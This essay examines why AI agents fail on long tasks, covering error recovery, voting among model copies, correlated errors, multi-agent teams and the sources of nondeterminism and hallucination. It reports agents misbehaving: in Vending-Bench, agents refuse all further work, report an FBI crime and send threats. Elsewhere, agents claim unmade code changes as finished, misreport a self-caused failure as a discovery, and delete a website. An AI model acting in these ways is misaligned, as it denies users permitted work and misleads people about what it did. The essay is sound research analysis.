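Zhao shows that repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed in two runs of a one-hour task as in one run of an equally difficult two-hour task, since both involve two hours of the same risk. If most of the danger comes early, the agent should be less likely to succeed in both short runs than in the long one, because it has to get through the dangerous part twice.

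By the same logic, if the risk of failure stays constant during a task, the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding in all four of four runs should be a quarter of its ordinary 50% horizon. If the risk falls, that length should be shorter than a quarter. Merlet Echavarría measured it at 40% to 50% of the horizon, which suggests that the risk does not fall during a task and may rise.

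Zhao's own tests found no convincing sign of a falling hazard rate in any model. In METR's older data, they found signs that the rate rises at least part of the time for five leading models. In the newer data, this result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that long tasks vary no more in difficulty than short ones. And a rising rate could simply mean that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time it takes a person. To find out, researchers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did with their sums.

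### What recovery changes

METR's success rates measure only whether the final result passed, so they don't show whether a successful agent avoided serious errors or noticed and repaired them.

If an agent makes an error on a share e of its steps and repairs a share c of those errors in time, its effective error rate is e(1 − c). Repairing nine out of ten errors therefore helps as much as making a tenth as many. An agent that makes errors on 1% of its steps and repairs none of them has a 50% chance of success after 69 steps. If it repairs 90% of its errors, its chance falls to 50% after 693 steps, and if it repairs 99%, after 6,931.

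Checking can also introduce errors. Suppose the agent repairs 90% of its errors, but false alarms lead it to spoil one correct step in a thousand. Its effective error rate is then about 0.2% instead of 0.1%, and its 50% length falls from 693 steps to about 348.

Good tests combined with the ability to start again are even more powerful. If a job has 10,000 steps and the agent succeeds at each one 99% of the time, its chance of finishing in one go without an error is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. Suppose instead that the job is divided into 100 stages of 100 steps, each ending with a perfectly reliable test, and the agent can restart any stage it fails. It passes a stage 37% of the time, so it needs 2.7 attempts per stage on average. It is then almost certain to finish the job, and does so in about 27,300 steps, less than three times the minimum. This is why Miranda's question about verifiers matters so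 much. The calculation assumes a reliable test and a way to undo failed attempts, which many jobs lack.

An agent's horizon can keep growing without limit from one generation to the next only if its unrepaired error rate, e(1 − c), keeps falling towards zero. Better checking can't achieve this alone if the agent can't detect some of its errors. If it makes errors at 1% of steps and can never detect one in twenty of them, its 50% length can't exceed about 1,386 steps, however often it checks. To go beyond that, it must make fewer errors, or something outside it must catch the ones it misses.

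A single agent that could finish tasks of any length would have to meet a stricter condition, which is that its hazard rate falls fast enough to keep the total risk over an endless task finite. If the risk is 1% at the first step, a quarter of 1% at the second, a ninth of 1% at the third and so on, the total is only 1.6%, and the agent has a 98% chance of finishing however long the task is. If the risk falls more slowly, to half of 1% at the second step and a third of 1% at the third, the total grows without limit and the chance of success approaches zero. But that chance takes about 10³⁰ steps to fall to one half, far more than any real job contains, so a mathematical proof that an agent must eventually fail may have no practical importance.

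### Whether agents notice their mistakes

The evidence on how well agents detect their own errors is mixed. Sinha and colleagues found that prompting non-reasoning models to check their answers only partly prevented self-conditioning. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer agents were better at telling their successes from their failures in customer service, but not in GAIA's open-ended tasks. In its experiment at Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit too low and reported the resulting failures as a discovery. More checking of the same kind might not have helped, because the agent had already looked at the results and misread them.

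An agent also has to notice its errors in time. The one that wiped a developer's website in July 2026 recognized its error within minutes, but it needed to notice the wrong address before running the command.

Agents are more likely to recover from an error when it leaves a visible trace, such as a failed test or a message that contradicts what they expected. They still have to interpret the trace correctly, and early agents were often very bad at this, as the simulation described below showed.

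### A year in the vending-machine business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put agents in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each agent began with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and tell a second agent when to refill the machine. None of this is hard, but a run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens. The agent could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens, though it had tools for keeping notes.

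The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory over five runs. One person who tried the same job for five hours finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run made no sales and ended with $476, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

Most of these runs began with the same small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived. The second agent then reported there was nothing to put in the machine. A person would probably have waited until the afternoon and looked again, but the agents tended to decide that something was seriously wrong.

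In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed. When the daily $2 fee continued, it reported a financial crime to the FBI and refused all further work. In another run, OpenAI's o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing the commands it meant to use instead of issuing them. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the storeroom only once, before its goods arrived. It accused the supplier of keeping its money and sent increasingly furious legal threats, eventually giving the supplier one second to pay.

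A few agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it worked out from the date on a delivery email that the goods had arrived, and it began selling again. Evidence of the mistake had been available for much of that time.

A full memory doesn't explain these breakdowns. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its context had filled up. Across the models, the day the context filled and the day sales stopped were only weakly correlated (0.17). GPT-4o mini did worse when Backlund and Petersson gave it more memory. The pattern looks more like self-conditioning. Once the recent text consisted mainly of an agent's complaints about a failed business, the most likely continuation was more complaints. But Backlund and Petersson didn't test this explanation.

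*Vending-Bench 2*, from Backlund and Petersson's company Andon Labs, is harder than its predecessor. Agents must now run the business for a simulated year. Some suppliers try to cheat them, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers close down and unhappy customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model writes 60 to 100 million tokens.

GPT-6 Astra finished the year with an average of $15,515 in the bank, and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of declining performance. Not all of the newest models do as well. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5 and only $5,422 for Claude Fable 5.1.

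Some of the progress may come from better note-taking and reminder tools, which Andon Labs added to the simulation at the same time as it changed the models. Whatever the cause, the result is hard to reconcile with LeCun's argument. To have an even chance of writing 60 million tokens without a fatal error, a model would need an error rate of about one in 87 million tokens. The models make mistakes far more often than that. Andon Labs says they misremember prices "all the time", so it counts a false price as a lie only if the model had the true one in its context or made the number up on purpose. Most of the mistakes do little harm or get corrected.

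The top models still earn far less than they might. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, four times what GPT-6 Astra made. That figure is calculated, and nobody has earned that much in the simulation. If the estimate is roughly right, the best agents now lose more money to mediocre strategy than to breakdowns.

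How many errors an agent can repair also depends partly on the job. If an agent running a vending machine pays too much for soda, it loses a few dollars and can find another supplier the next day, but an agent that deletes a database may be unable to recover it. Replit made more of its agent's mistakes repairable without changing the model, by separating its test databases from its live ones and improving its rollback.

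## Can many unreliable copies make a reliable whole?

An agent can't fix a mistake it doesn't notice, but a second agent might notice it. Engineers have long built reliable machines out of unreliable parts by giving several parts the same job and comparing the results. Copies of an AI agent are cheap enough to use this way in very large numbers. Whether the group is more reliable than one agent depends mainly on whether the copies make the same mistakes.

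### Von Neumann's threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann first presented the theory of how unreliable parts can make a reliable whole in lectures in 1952, and published it in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). He considered circuits of simple parts, each of which gives the wrong output with some fixed probability. *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* (Leverentz and Thomas, 2018) summarizes his result that, with enough redundancy, the error rate of the whole circuit can come as close to zero as the designer likes. This works only if each part's error rate is below a threshold and the parts fail independently.

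Suppose three agents answer the same yes-or-no question, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, whatever the others answer. A majority vote is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, which has a probability of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If agents make errors independently and each is wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 2.8% of the time, and a vote of nine is wrong 0.09% of the time. But if each agent is wrong 60% of the time, a vote of three is wrong 65% of the time, and adding more agents raises the error rate further.

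The calculation assumes that nobody miscounts the votes. In von Neumann's circuits, the parts that do the counting fail too. If a counter gives the wrong output with probability ε, and each of its three inputs is wrong with probability η, its output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

When a signal passes through many layers of such votes, its error rate settles at

η = ½(1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε)))

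With counters that fail 1% of the time, the signal's error rate stays at about 1.03%, however many layers it passes through. With counters that fail 10% of the time, it settles at 14.6%. If they fail more than one time in six, the signal decays until it is no better than a coin toss. Other circuit designs have different thresholds. To get below the error rate of the last counter, von Neumann carried each signal on a bundle of many wires and read the bundle as a whole.

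The threshold can be a serious obstacle. In *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, the neuroscientist Warren McCulloch recalls that von Neumann was unhappy with his result because it required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain. The machine also needs redundancy for as long as it runs. Gács (1986) notes that stored information decays unless the machine actively maintains it, so reliable computation with unreliable parts needs a great many parts working in parallel.

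For AI agents, independence is harder to achieve than a low error rate. If each agent is again wrong 10% of the time, but some of these errors occur on questions that every agent gets wrong, a vote can correct only the other errors.

| Share of errors common to all agents | Error rate, vote of three | Error rate, vote of nine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.09% |
| 20% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
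| 80% | 8.1% | 8.0% |

If the agents share half of their errors, nine agents are hardly better than three, and a million would still be wrong 5% of the time. This problem is called correlated failure. Several agents fail on the same cases, so a vote or a second opinion doesn't catch the error.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the most impressive demonstration of voting with language models. It used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models working alone could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but failed almost every time with more.

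Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to several fresh copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap model that doesn't reason before answering. Each copy's prompt contained a general strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the copy had to reply with the next move and the resulting position. The system accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the new position to the next group of copies. It completed every move correctly.

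The mathematics shows why such a small lead was enough. If a copy gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The table shows what a 90% chance of completing all the moves would require if errors were independent.

| Error rate of one copy | Lead required | Average votes per move |
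|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 40% | 40 | 200 |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. At a 1% error rate, a task a thousand times longer would need a lead of six instead of four. This is a strong answer to the argument that errors must accumulate over a long task, since a model that gets one step in ten wrong could still complete a million steps at about ten times the cost of running each step once.

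Dividing the task into single moves is essential. If each copy had to produce a block of 1,000 moves and was 99% accurate on each move, only about one attempt in 23,000 would be fully correct. Wrong attempts would seldom match one another, so the system would need a huge number of attempts before any answer gained a lead.

The researchers also had to deal with correlated errors. A few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. When a reply ran past about 700 tokens, the model was often going round in circles, and its error rate rose to around 10%. The system therefore discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, instead of trying to extract an answer from them. This had little effect on the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If each copy had had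 a 60% chance of choosing the same wrong answer on even one move, that answer would have won 77% of the time with a required lead of three votes, and 98% of the time with a required lead of ten.

The puzzle also suits voting unusually well. The prompt included a strategy under which every move had exactly one right answer, and a program could tell whether two answers were the same. The researchers acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code would also solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, not devise one. They also report promising results from preliminary experiments in which agents voted on how to divide up the multiplication of large numbers. But much real work has no known division into small steps, and two good answers to a question such as which experiment to run next may have nothing in common.

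### Why separate agents make the same mistakes

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that the majority of versions agree on. According to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, but its cost largely confined it to safety-critical systems. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people are trying it again.

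*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 versions that people wrote independently from one specification. The versions were individually very reliable. But *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The result was controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some supporters of N-version programming of misrepresenting the experiment.

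Programmers who work separately can still make the same mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that programs fail on 1% of inputs on average. If all inputs are equally hard, two programs both fail on one input in 10,000. But if every failure falls on the hardest 2% of inputs, where each program has an even chance of failing, they both fail on one input in 200, which is 50 times as often.

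Testing also can't easily show that a system is free of shared errors. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in ten billion runs. Confirming that rate would take many billions of tests. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

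Language models have more in common than those programmers did, including much of their training text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their companies and designs differed.

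This last finding is the most worrying for anyone who hopes that progress will solve the problem. As models improve, they make fewer errors, but a larger proportion of those errors are ones that other good models also make. Some of the agreement may be harmless. If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, for example, good models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. Multiple-choice questions also have only a few wrong answers, some of them designed to be tempting, so models are more likely to choose the same one.

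Even so, shared errors are common. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000, and on some of them every model chose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote could not identify which one. Comparing the vote with the best model is a little unfair, since the other 14 were weaker, but it is the comparison that matters to a user who could have used the best model alone.

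### Copies of one model

Copies of a single model are the hardest case because they share knowledge, habits and blind spots. If they also start from the same text, they differ only in the random choice of tokens. A vote among them can remove run-to-run variation but not errors the model tends to repeat. Adding votes makes the model's most likely answer to each question more certain to win, whether or not it is right.

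In METR's results for GPT-5, only about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon gave mixed results; the model always succeeded or always failed on the rest. Voting can change the outcome only for the mixed third. If the model usually succeeds on half of those tasks and usually fails on the other half, voting makes the successes and the failures reliable, and the average success rate doesn't change. A test that can recognize a correct result helps more, because the model then needs to succeed only once in many attempts. It would eventually complete all the mixed tasks, raising its success rate from about one half to two thirds.

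Agents that do real work also repeat their mistakes. A coding agent may misread a bug report the same way on every run and each time submit a plausible fix that fails the tests. Anyone who judged the agent by its consistency would trust it most then.

Disagreement between runs can still be a useful warning. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) treats it as a sign that an agent is uncertain, which makes it a good reason to have a person check the result. But agreement doesn't prove the agent is right, because running it again can't reveal an error it makes every time.

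Several changes can make copies' errors less alike:

- **Different contexts.** A copy with a fresh context doesn't see the earlier mistakes that might lead it to make more. Meyerson and colleagues also suggest rewording the prompt for each copy, in case a particular phrase causes the error.
- **Different roles.** A reviewer that gets the specification and the finished work, but not the author's reasoning, has to reach its own conclusion. It will still approve an error that it would have made itself.
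- **Different models.** Another company's model has different training, but the leaderboard results suggest that it will share many of the same errors.
- **Outside evidence.** A test, a measurement or an answer from the user doesn't depend on what the model believes.

The evidence for mixing models is weak so far. Kim, Garg and colleagues also used some models to mark other models' answers. Each marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was often larger for models from the marker's own company, so using a reviewer from another company helps somewhat. But better models share more errors, so the reviewers a company would most like to use may be the least independent.

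### Dividing the work

So far, every copy has done the same job. Companies more often divide a large job among agents, which is faster but makes errors more likely to ruin the whole. If a job has n parts, each part goes wrong with probability p, and one bad part spoils the result, the job fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A job with ten parts and a 5% error rate per part fails 40% of the time, eight times the failure rate of a single part. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that this ratio cannot exceed the number of parts, and shows how a central agent that checks each part can reduce it. If the central agent catches 80% of the errors in time for someone to fix them, the ten-part job fails less than 10% of the time.

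*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers mostly at Google, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and gave teams and single agents the same total budget for reasoning.

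| Structure | How it works | Average success | Turns per task | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work alone and a program joins their outputs | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | All agents debate with one another | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | A lead agent assigns and checks the work | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
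| Hybrid | A lead agent, with some debate between the others | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the text the agents produced, of the extra work that their coordination failures caused. It doesn't mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often as a single agent, which would be impossible because the single agent already failed more than half the time. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often. In the independent teams, a program joined the agents' outputs together without a vote, so the result isn't evidence against voting.

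The type of task mattered far more than the average suggests. In financial analysis, a centralized team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could read the news, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, and the lead agent combined their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and success fell from 56.8% to 17.0% for independent teams. A single agent made a wall from blocks of stone in three steps. It looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, and used up its budget on messages.

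Teams also helped less when the single agent was already good, and adding agents usually did harm once the single agent's success rate was above about 45%. This pattern held up best in the study's statistical checks, but it partly reflects the equal budgets given to teams and single agents. Every message an agent wrote left less of the budget for reasoning, whereas people often use teams to spend more computing on a problem. The strongest models in the main comparison were also of GPT-5's generation, and two of the six task sets had only 20 tasks for each combination of model and team.

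The researchers also tried mixing stronger and weaker models on web research. Mixed teams with a lead agent did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams without a lead agent did 2 points better, mostly because of their stronger members. Any benefit from models making different mistakes was therefore too small to make up for including the weaker models.

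### Agents that have to cooperate

The parts of a job are often not separate, because one agent's work has to fit with another's. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 652 programming tasks. In each task, two agents each had to add a different feature to the same software. The features were compatible but usually required changes to the same or closely related code. The agents worked in separate copies of the project and could message each other at any time. At the end, a program merged their changes and tested both features.

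Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on only about 25% of the tasks. A single agent building both features succeeded about twice as often. In a smaller experiment of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each agent had simply had the same independent chance of completing its own part, success would have fallen only to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The rest of the decline presumably came from the growing difficulty of keeping the agents' work compatible.

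The agents spent up to 20% of their steps messaging each other. This reduced the number of places where their changes collided, but it didn't make them more likely to succeed. They were fairly good at agreeing who would edit which lines but bad at agreeing what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed the values their code would use.

Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failures to find the causes:

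- **Wrong expectations (42%).** One agent explained its plan clearly, and the other carried on as if that work would not happen.
- **Broken commitments (32%).** An agent promised a change, and sometimes reported it as finished, but didn't make it.
- **Poor communication (26%).** Agents left questions unanswered or failed to pass on what their partner needed to know.

The agents misunderstood each other even though they were copies of the same model. Despite their shared training, one copy doesn't know what another has just done, because that information exists only in the other's context. The separate workspaces made the problem worse, since neither agent could check a claim by looking at its partner's code, as human programmers normally can. The study didn't test human pairs, so it doesn't show that people would have done better under the same restrictions.

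Successful pairs confirmed who would do what, named exact lines and files, and settled disagreements before writing any code. Pairs that sent a plan in their first message had conflicting changes 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the others. These habits needed no new abilities, which suggests that training could make them routine. Letting agents see each other's work would help too. The low scores are therefore better evidence about the models and tools of 2025 than about a lasting limit on teamwork.

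Communication also gives errors a way to spread. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models a false claim in a team of agents much as an epidemiologist models a disease. Suppose that in each round an agent has a small chance β of accepting the claim from any one colleague who believes it, and a chance δ of abandoning the claim if it already believes it. If every agent listens to m others, the claim spreads when

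βm > δ

With β at 5% and nine colleagues, agents need more than a 45% chance of correcting themselves in each round to stop an error from spreading. With only two colleagues, 10% is enough. In the experiments, errors spread fastest in teams where most messages passed through one agent or where every agent had many connections. A lead agent limits errors in Kim, Gu and colleagues' study, but if it accepts a false claim instead of checking it, it passes the claim on to everyone.

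### Ten thousand agents on one proof

These results seem to conflict with the largest agent runs of 2026. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They found a solution, which OpenAI published in September. If coordination always became harder at the rate seen in CooperBench, a team that size could not have achieved anything.

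Mathematics suits large groups of agents better than the CooperBench tasks do, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. Failed attempts waste some computing but don't affect whether the final proof is correct. If one attempt at a step has only a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one that works, and checking them all will identify it. Majority voting would be useless here, because nearly all of the attempts are wrong.

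The work of proving a theorem can also be divided among agents, because once a checker has accepted an intermediate result, other agents can rely on it without knowing who found it or how. In CooperBench, an agent had to take its partner's word that a change existed. With formal proof, the agent can rely on the checker instead. Khatua and colleagues recommend the same approach for programming, suggesting that agents exchange commitments that a partner can verify.

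The Navier–Stokes run therefore shows that a very large group of fallible agents can produce a reliable result when their work has to pass a reliable checker. It doesn't show that the same agents could run a factory or a military campaign, where nobody can test each decision before it takes effect. In October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, which shows that the checker matters even in mathematics.

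### When another copy helps

Dividing work multiplies errors and checking it removes them, so a single job can involve both effects. Suppose a job has 100 parts that must all be right, and one agent gets each part wrong 1% of the time.

| Arrangement | Chance that the job fails |
|---|---|
| One agent per part, no checking | 63% |
| Three agents vote on each part, with independent errors | 2.9% |
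| Three agents vote on each part, with 10% of errors common to all | 12% |
| Unlimited agents vote on each part, with 10% of errors common to all | 9.5% |
| One agent per part, and a test leads to the repair of 99% of errors | 1% |

Extra copies reduce error when they check one another's work, disagree when one is wrong, and catch the mistake before it causes harm. They increase error when each does part of the task that nobody checks, or when they pass on claims they can't verify. As copies are added, even a modest overlap in their errors soon matters more than their number. In this example, going from three copies to an unlimited number lowers the failure rate by only about two percentage points, while a single agent with a good test fails far less often than either group. Once the copies have removed the errors they don't share, only a better model or information from outside the group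 can make the group more reliable.

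## Is some error built into how language models work?

Copies of one model can catch one another's mistakes only where their answers differ, and much of that difference comes from chance, because models draw their words at random. Engineers can already remove most of this randomness, which some people think will always make models erratic, but removing it doesn't make a model right. Others cite mathematical proofs that no model can be right about everything, but an agent can often escape the proofs' assumptions by using tools or declining to answer.

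### Why identical requests get different answers

Most of the variation is deliberate, because a program draws each token at random. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. If the model gives token i the score zᵢ, the token's probability at temperature T is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, the probabilities become 69% and 31% at 0.5, and 88% and 12% at 0.2. At zero, the program always takes the token with the highest score.

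The same request should then always get the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines, 2025) traces this to how servers group requests, which can change the order in which numbers are added. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order can change the total. For example, a computer gets 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). When Horace He added the same eight numbers in random orders, he got 102 different totals.

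A language model can give different results for the same request because the server handles a different number of requests together, called the batch size, at different times. When the batch is large, the server can give each sum to a single core of a chip. When the batch is small, the server splits each sum among several cores to keep them busy, then combines the parts. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the result looks random to them. Many engineers blamed the chips, whose cores work in parallel and may finish in a different order each time, but a chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time.

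Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that choice.

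The team then rewrote the three operations whose order of addition depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The new code was slower. In a test with a smaller model, it took 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers, though the team had made little effort to optimize it. This source of variation is therefore an engineering problem that can be fixed with some loss of speed.

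Rounding can affect whether an answer is right as well as how the model words it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a small reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9%, and its answer length by up to 9,000 tokens, when the number and type of chips and the batch size were changed. Reasoning models are especially vulnerable because a small difference early on can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning.

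An agent's behavior also varies between runs because its surroundings change. A search engine returns new results, a colleague edits a file, or a tool times out. Any of these changes the text in the agent's context, and so does even a different timestamp in a log. Exact arithmetic makes two runs identical only if the agent reads exactly the same text in both. Researchers can arrange this by testing agents on frozen copies of websites and databases, but the surroundings of an agent at work keep changing.

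### What a deterministic model still gets wrong

A deterministic model always gives the same answer to the same text, whether or not the answer is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Without randomness, it would have given the same wrong date each time, and the user would have had no conflicting answers to warn them of the error. Determinism does help developers, because they can rerun a repeatable failure to check whether a change has fixed it.

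Making an agent deterministic doesn't protect it against rewording either. A synonym or an extra comma changes the input, and when two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one the model chooses, just as rounding can. Rabanser and colleagues found that some agents did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded. If a deterministic agent succeeds with nine of ten wordings of a request, users who each word it their own way will still see it fail about one time in ten.

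### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is the same on every run and how much varies. They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

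Suppose, for example, that a model passes a test in a share p of its runs, with a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0. Its average squared error is 1 − p, of which (1 − p)² is squared bias and p(1 − p) is variance. Incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which here equals p. A model that always fails the test therefore has an incoherence of 0, while one that fails once in ten runs has an incoherence of 0.9. Over many tests, incoherence is the total variance divided by the total error.

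They applied this squared-error version to SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, and a related version to multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually having each model answer every question at least 30 times. For the multiple-choice questions, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt from run to run, so the variance on those questions partly reflects sensitivity to context.

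The clearest result was that, on every set of tasks, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter runs of the same question, split at the median length. The longer runs were more incoherent but about as accurate. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes the incoherence. A model that is unsure may both reason longer and change its answer more often, and a long argument can make more wrong options look plausible than a short one can.

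Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions, but model size had no consistent effect on incoherence. On the easy questions, the remaining errors became more repeatable, while on the hardest, incoherence stayed level or rose, though the data were noisy. A rise in incoherence can result from improvement. In the pass-or-fail example, when a larger model starts to pass a test that smaller ones always failed, p rises above zero, and incoherence rises with it.

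The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they improved more quickly at identifying the right target than at reaching it consistently.

Critics objected to the word "incoherence" and to what the researchers inferred from it about superintelligent systems. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM points out that a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would count as hugely incoherent, although it hardly errs. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, conceded that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy. The revised post states that the measure describes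 what errors look like, not how often they occur.

Reliability depends more on how often errors occur than on what share of the error is due to variance. Suppose a model's error falls from 10% to 0.1% while the share due to variance rises from 50% to 90%. The error due to variance still falls, from 5% to 0.09%. The study therefore doesn't show that error can't fall below some level. It suggests that on long tasks, more of the error is of a kind that repetition can reduce. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. But they warn that an agent often can't average its actions, because it can't undo them.

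### Facts that appear only once

Experiments like these describe particular models, but a mathematical proof can apply to every future model that meets its assumptions. The best-known proofs are about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) assume that a model is calibrated, meaning that it produces each kind of statement about as often as ordinary text does. Training a model to predict text pushes it towards calibration. They consider arbitrary facts that no rule can predict, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday.

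Suppose a fifth of the lunches mentioned in the training text appear there only once. A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing then estimates that about a fifth of the lunches mentioned in new text will be absent from the training text. To match ordinary text, a calibrated model must also mention unfamiliar lunches about a fifth of the time. It can't tell which of these lunches really happened, and far more of the possible lunches are made up than real. So about a fifth of its statements about lunch will be false.

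The theorem puts this more precisely. With a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300R − 7/√n

Here M is the share of facts seen exactly once, C is how far the model is from calibration, R is the number of true statements divided by the number of false ones, and n is the number of training documents. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates for every right one, 300R is 0.82, so the bound is above zero only if M is larger than that. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues later proved a version that replaces 300R with about 2R and also covers models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". Under this version, if a fifth of the birthdays appear once among a billion training examples, a calibrated model must get at least 19% wrong.

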